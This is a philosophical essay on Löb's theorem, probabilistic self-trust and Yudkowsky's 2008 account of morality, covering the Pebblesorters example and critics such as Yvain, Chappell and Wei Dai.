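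I doubt the comparison quite works, because PA+1 has axioms about a weaker theory, while Yudkowsky is using induction to judge induction. He avoids Self-PA's problem because his conclusion is empirical and could have come out differently. If induction had a terrible record, we would inductively expect more failures. Anti-induction lacks this check, because by its own rule a worse record is a stronger reason to expect success. This difference is real, but it wouldn't persuade an Anti-Inductor, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim it would.

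A better parallel may be the difference between being sound and proving soundness. The Anti-Inductors resemble U, which is consistent but mistaken. Induction works if the world is regular enough, whether or not anyone can justify it without circular reasoning.

### Self-trust with probabilities

People believe things to varying degrees, so it matters what happens to Löb's theorem when probabilities replace proofs. In March 2013 Yudkowsky reported a partial answer by Paul Christiano in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. One difficulty is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." It is true if you give it 29% and false if you give it 30% or more, so someone who knows their own probabilities exactly can't settle on a sensible number.

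Christiano's solution makes that knowledge very slightly inexact. If the system's probability for a claim lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does, however close a and b are, but it is never certain of the exact value. It can therefore give the sentence a probability of almost exactly 30%, and think there is about a 30% chance that the actual probability is a tiny bit lower. Christiano and his collaborators proved that such an assignment exists but did not show how to compute it, and Yudkowsky warned that this didn't yet resolve the Löbian obstacle for self-modifying AI.

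*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presented a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it runs. They proved that, in the long run, the algorithm roughly trusts its later probabilities. If it supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 70%, then under that supposition it now gives the claim about 70% or more. It never becomes certain that PA is consistent. Its trust in its later probabilities is much closer to the trust a sensible person has in their own future opinions than anything in Self-PA.

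Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask instead when an agent would choose to leave its own future decisions alone. They cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketch proofs that certain agents have no reason to modify themselves. In the simplest case, the agent picks its whole plan at once, so it has no later decisions to trust. When the agent decides one step at a time, the first proof assumes that its separate choices never work against each other. They acknowledge that this is unsatisfying, writing that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

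### Can PA vouch for itself after all?

A reader of *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* asked how the post can be reconciled with the logician Sergei Artemov's *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), which gives a proof of PA's consistency that can be formalised in PA. Gödel's second theorem still stands, but Artemov argues that logicians have been trying to prove the wrong statement in PA.

*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2024) gives an example. It starts with PA, adds an axiom stating that PA is consistent, then another stating that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on forever. The theory with all these axioms is called the tower here. Any derivation in the tower uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a derivation in one of the theories built along the way, and the next axiom states that this theory is consistent. Hence the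 derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. This argument can be carried out inside the tower for any given derivation, but by Gödel's theorem the tower can't prove the single sentence "the tower is consistent".

Artemov does something similar for PA. PA has no formula for truth in general, but it does have one for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a derivation, take the formula that covers all its lines, show that every line is true by that standard, and note that 0 = 1 isn't. This is a procedure for turning any derivation into a PA proof that the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1, and PA proves that the procedure always works. In other words:

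PA proves that, for every x, *PA proves* that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove the statement "for every x, PA proves that x does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA." Without the words "PA proves that", this would be PA's consistency statement. But removing them means going from "PA proves it" to "it is so" for every x at once, and PA can't do that without proving its own consistency.

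Two papers differ on how much reassurance this provides. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that the supposed unprovability of consistency is "dead as a foundational barrier", and that self-verifying AI faces one less obstacle. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory but concludes more cautiously that such proofs are stronger than a case-by-case check, weaker than the usual consistency statement, and no challenge to Gödel's theorem.

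The milder view seems right to me, because a worthless procedure meets the same formal standard. The procedure checks whether a given x codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the procedure writes out the check as a proof that it doesn't. If x does, PA is inconsistent and proves anything, including that x doesn't code such a proof. PA can verify that this procedure always produces the required proof. Artemov excludes it by requiring a convincing informal argument behind the formal one, and points out that logicians make a similar judgement when they reject contrived formulas for consistency. That is a fair reply, but the reassurance then comes largely from the informal argument.

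The method doesn't let PA prove the consistency of PA plus "PA is consistent", a limit that Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) credits to Kurahashi and Sinclaire. Since PA+1 contains that theory, PA can't prove the consistency of PA+1 this way either.

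## What does the theorem contribute to Yudkowsky's account of morality?

By August 2008 Yudkowsky had spent weeks trying to explain what he meant by "do the right thing". Readers kept taking him to mean "do the human thing" or "do my own thing". His account of morality was already finished, and he brought in Löb's theorem to help readers tell the three apart.

### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky states his account most fully in *The Meaning of Right*, from late July 2008, where he asks what you would have to write down if you replaced the word "should" with what it stands for. For a simple machine that makes plans to save children, "should" stands for "leads to the child living". For a person, it stands for a list of questions too long to write out, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. The list also covers the kinds of argument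 that would change the person's mind. Someone's present values therefore only approximate the values they would hold after hearing every argument, which lets Yudkowsky treat the rejection of slavery as the correction of a mistake.

The list is fixed. Yudkowsky explains this with the word "sexy". It can take two inputs, an admirer and a person admired, so that the answer depends on who is looking. Or it can name one particular sense of sexiness, which needs only the person admired. He uses "right" in the second way. If "right" meant "what I want", killing would become right once someone slipped you a pill that made you want to kill people. On his account killing stays wrong, because "right" still refers to the same questions about who died and whether people are happy.

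Moral claims can then be true without any extra moral ingredient in physics. *The Meaning of Right* compares them to claims about remainders. If your brain automatically tagged every group of objects with its remainder on division by 5, 17 pebbles would look "two-ish". It would be true that 17 pebbles are two-ish and false that they are three-ish, even though two-ishness would not be a physical property like electric charge.

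Yudkowsky doesn't claim that moral arguments would move every possible mind. They would not move a machine whose only goal was to maximise the number of paperclips. But he expects a lot of overlap in the arguments that move humans, because their brains are so alike.

### The Pebblesorters

His main example is an imaginary species, the Pebblesorters, who devote their lives to building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters don't know this and argue case by case. To someone who thinks a heap of 91 is correct, they might show a row of 13 pebbles with a row of 7 at right angles to it. These are two sides of a rectangle of 91 pebbles, so 91 is not prime.

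Yudkowsky compares the Pebblesorters to PA. A proof in PA is a particular argument about numbers, and using PA to talk about proofs takes extra work. If someone showed the Pebblesorters a general test for prime numbers, and they recognised it with relief as what they had been looking for, they could then say "prime heaps are correct". That is closer to PA+1, which adds to PA the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. A Pebblesorter who called a heap correct because Pebblesorters judge it correct would be closer to Self-PA, which includes the assumption that whatever Self-PA itself proves is true.

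| Theory | Pebblesorter's reason | Human's reason |
|---|---|---|
| PA | these two rows make 91 | the train will hit the child |
| PA+1 | prime heaps are correct | saving lives is right |
| Self-PA | we judge this heap correct | we judge this act right |

The comparison is loose, and Yudkowsky says that the moral case is not exactly analogous. PA+1 adds trust in a method of proof, so its moral counterpart would be "the arguments that normally move us are reliable" rather than a list of things we value. The last row fits even less well. Self-PA reasons in a circle, proves everything and so contradicts itself. Someone who thinks an act is right because they judge it right also reasons in a circle, but they need not contradict themselves. They are more like the self-predicting calculator, which can give any answer and be correct.

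Yudkowsky argues that humans and Pebblesorters don't disagree about anything. A human who scatters a heap of 3 pebbles isn't denying that 3 is prime, and a Pebblesorter who ignores a child in danger doesn't think that the child's death is right. You can tell from their arguments that they have different subjects. Pebblesorters point to rows of pebbles, while humans say things like "hatred makes people harm themselves in order to harm others more". The two species might still fight over a gravel pit, but they wouldn't be disagreeing about any claim.

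### Why not "h-right"?

Some readers wanted parallel labels, with Pebblesorters doing what is "p-right" and humans doing what is "h-right". Yudkowsky had used "p-right" himself and came to think it had added to the confusion. The term sounds like another kind of rightness, but the Pebblesorters' subject is prime numbers.

Yudkowsky avoided "h-right" on purpose, because it suggests that being human is what makes an act right. His reasons for saving a child are that the child will live, be happy and have fun. Human nature isn't among these reasons, just as no fact about Pebblesorters comes into the proof that 91 isn't prime. Evolution explains why such reasons move us, and he is glad that it gave us brains like this, but he doesn't think evolution justifies anything. This is what he means when he says there is no licence to be human.

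The logic is most useful for distinguishing the claim "saving the child is right" from the claim "humans would approve of saving the child". These are different claims even if both are true, just as C differs from □C, the claim that PA can prove C. If everyone took the pill, humans would approve of killing, but killing would still be wrong.

### Is this relativism under another name?

Yvain, a commenter now better known as the blogger Scott Alexander, had also suggested "h-right", and he was not persuaded. He imagined an umpire who decides every close call in favour of one team. A second umpire always follows a rulebook, but he wrote it himself, with a rule favouring that team. The second umpire's calls are correct by the rulebook, yet he is no fairer than the first. Similarly, he argued, Yudkowsky's "right" doesn't mention humans, but only a human would have picked it out of all the possible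 standards.

Larry D'Anna defended Yudkowsky against the charge of moral relativism. He argued that if noticing that Pebblesorters care about primes instead of morality makes Yudkowsky a moral relativist, then noticing that humans care about morality instead of primes should make him a relativist about primes, which nobody would call him.

Yvain replied that by this standard nobody could be a relativist about anything. Physicists say that the time between two events is relative to the observer. We could define "time" as time measured on Earth, and say that travellers on a fast spaceship measure "s-time" instead. We would then no longer call time relative, but the physics would be the same.

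Each of them has a point. Yudkowsky is not a relativist if moral relativism means that moral claims are true only relative to a person, group or species, because on his account "killing is wrong" doesn't become false when a different species considers it. But the standard that the word "right" refers to does depend on what the people using it are like. Yvain's example shows that these two claims are compatible.

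In a later exchange Yudkowsky agreed that a theory of morality that referred explicitly to humans would be relativist, but denied that his does. The reader he was answering then clarified the complaint. The reader accepted that changing humans wouldn't change what is right, and that Pebblesorters who consulted their own brains would get the wrong answer. The reader's worry was that humans call this standard "right" because of the brains they happen to have, and that no neutral argument could lead a Pebblesorter to care about it. Yudkowsky accepts that no neutral argument could do this, but doesn't think it matters.

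The umpire comparison is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky. An umpire owes fairness to both teams because they are playing the same game, and Yudkowsky thinks humans and Pebblesorters are playing different ones. But many people expect morality to bind any reasoning being, and his account does give that up.

### Can you know in advance that your own values are right?

In 2011 the philosopher Richard Chappell restated Yudkowsky's theory in two parts. First, "right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things like life and happiness. Second, it has that meaning because the speaker, perhaps after ideal reflection, wants X, Y and Z. The speaker's desires explain how the word got its meaning but aren't part of that meaning. Chappell thought that people who took Yudkowsky to be saying "right means what I want" were confusing the two parts.

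He still rejected the theory, partly because it would let people know *a priori* that their own fundamental values are right. A metal bar in Paris once defined the metre. Anyone who knew the definition knew without measuring that the bar was one metre long, even though it would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. Similarly, on Yudkowsky's theory, you can know without investigating that your fundamental values are right, even though a pill could have given you different ones.

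This is harmless for a bar but seems too easy for morality. Chappell thought we could sensibly wonder whether even our most carefully considered values were on the right track. He also thought that two people could know all the facts and their logical consequences and still disagree about abortion. Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that such people mean different things by "right" and so do not really disagree.

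Several readers replied that nobody knows exactly what their fundamental values are, so anyone can be mistaken about whether a particular act is right. Chappell accepted this but didn't think it was enough, because you could still be certain that your fundamental values were right, whatever they turned out to be. Another reader answered that the objectivity he wanted was impossible, since information about morality exists only in minds like ours. Chappell replied that in that case we should say nothing is really right or wrong, a view philosophers call error theory.

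This seems to bring back the self-trust that Yudkowsky warned against. It doesn't cause the same collapse, though, because no particular action follows from "my fundamental values are right, whatever they are".

But the comparison with PA+1 also fails. PA+1 is safe because PA is sound, and PA's soundness depends on facts about numbers. In Yudkowsky's account of morality, our framework determines what "right" refers to. Our current opinions can be wrong by the standard of that framework, but there is no further standard by which the framework itself could be wrong. Induction also differs from morality here, because the Anti-Inductors lose their bets and nothing similar could happen to someone with the wrong fundamental values.

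Yudkowsky would say there is no further question to ask. According to *The Meaning of Right*, asking why happiness is good is like asking why 4 = 4, since happiness is part of what "good" stands for. Chappell would reply with the philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument, which says that we can still sensibly ask whether an act is good, whatever natural property it has. Löb's theorem doesn't help settle this disagreement.

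### What if moral arguments lead to different places?

IL, a commenter on the self-trust post, raised a problem unrelated to confusing levels. Moral arguments change our values, but our values also determine which arguments we accept. One person might therefore end up with different values depending on which arguments they heard first. In that case, there would be no single ideal morality for their present values to approximate.

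Another commenter, Jadagul, made the condition more exact. If experiencing one set of facts and then another changes your values, there is a single endpoint only if experiencing them in the opposite order brings you to the same values. Jadagul saw no reason why this should always hold. Someone replied that any effect of the order would itself be an error to correct, like the effect of a pill. But to correct it you would need to know which order had caused the error, and you might judge that differently depending on which values you ended up with.

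Yudkowsky replied that he had never said there would be a single outcome. Readers were thinking of "coherent extrapolated volition", his proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. He explained that "coherent" meant the AI should act only on the parts where a person's possible endpoints agree, and keep the other options open. He admitted there would be a real dilemma if large parts of humanity were already heading for different endpoints.

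This is sensible advice for someone designing an AI, but it leaves open what "right" refers to where the endpoints differ. Wei Dai, who had argued with Yudkowsky about Löb's theorem on the SL4 mailing list in 2004, raised this problem. Yudkowsky identifies "right" with the morality he would have after hearing all the arguments, to whatever extent that is coherent. If that morality were not coherent at all, "right" would refer to nothing. Wei Dai thought the word should still mean something in that case, since even our present preferences would be a better guide than nothing. He agreed that better definitions of "extrapolation" or "coherence" might make the general approach work.

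Complete incoherence seems unlikely, because it's hard to imagine any amount of honest argument leaving most people indifferent to a child on a railway track. Partial incoherence is much easier to imagine, and arithmetic is a better comparison for it than Löb's theorem. PA leaves some sentences undecided, and you can consistently add either such a sentence or its negation as a new axiom. People can still think that there is one true series of natural numbers, which these theories describe incompletely. One reader suggested that morality might be similar. Another answered that almost everyone accepts the same axioms for arithmetic, which settle much of what we want to know. If people disagreed about arithmetic as much as they do about morality, it would be harder to believe that they were all talking about the same numbers.

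### A premise or an exercise?

Yudkowsky's argument about morality doesn't use Löb's theorem as a premise. He had already drawn the main distinction in *The Meaning of Right*, three weeks before the cartoon and without using mathematical logic. There he imagines someone who says that interracial marriage is wrong because it disgusts them, and that this is their moral intuition. Yudkowsky answers that this person has mentioned an intuition instead of using one. Using one would mean giving an ordinary argument, for example that a marriage doesn't hurt anyone if both partners consent. There is no general rule that we must obey our intuitions, so having one doesn't by itself show that the marriage is wrong. He later drew the same contrast between PA and Self-PA.

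Yudkowsky himself claimed that working through the theorem's mathematics, and not just reading about it, had given him practice in keeping levels apart. He suspected that his readers lacked this practice.

There is very little evidence that it would have helped them. Yudkowsky guessed that the two people who solved the 2 = 1 puzzle would not object to his metaethics, and he was right about D'Anna, at least. But people who think like Yudkowsky may be more likely both to solve his puzzles and to agree with him, so this doesn't show that the logic made the difference.

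Other readers who knew the logic still objected. Yvain said he had followed the proof with difficulty and thought he understood it, but had the same objections as before. He isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's guess, because he hadn't solved the puzzle, but his objection doesn't depend on confusing the levels. Wei Dai knew the theorem years before the cartoon appeared. The reader who had complained about a standard chosen to fit human brains had once understood the cartoon, and promised to take seriously any reply that relied on it. Another reader, who thought Chappell's summary was excellent, said Yudkowsky had misdiagnosed the problem, since sophisticated readers could distinguish the levels and still find his theory too relativist.

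In 2011 a reader who specialised in metaethics still could not work out Yudkowsky's position, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the series had partly failed. He said "moral functionalism" was the nearest view he had found in academic philosophy. In his version, moral claims are true or false, but people don't always mean the same facts by "should", which can create an illusion of disagreement. This explanation would probably have helped philosophers more than the logic did. It also accepts part of what Chappell objected to, since Chappell thought such disagreements could be real.

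LessWrong readers returned to the question in October 2013, in a discussion of why people had misunderstood the series. One participant thought Yudkowsky had argued that human morality is what humans would want after ideal reflection, but had assumed that the same is true of any species and its morality. The participant also thought he had spent much of his effort on the side issue of whether changing human values tomorrow would change what we mean by "morality" today.

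Yudkowsky would not accept the second claim in those words, because he thinks Pebblesorters have no morality, only an interest in primes. But the criticism is partly fair. His argument against "h-right" answers the view that human approval makes things right. His more careful critics didn't hold that view, but wanted to know why this standard, out of all the possible ones, deserved to be called "right".

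Another participant thought that part of the series was aimed instead at people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is ethical and then do it. The Pebblesorters are a good answer to them, because a Pebblesorter could become much better at mathematics without becoming any more interested in human welfare.
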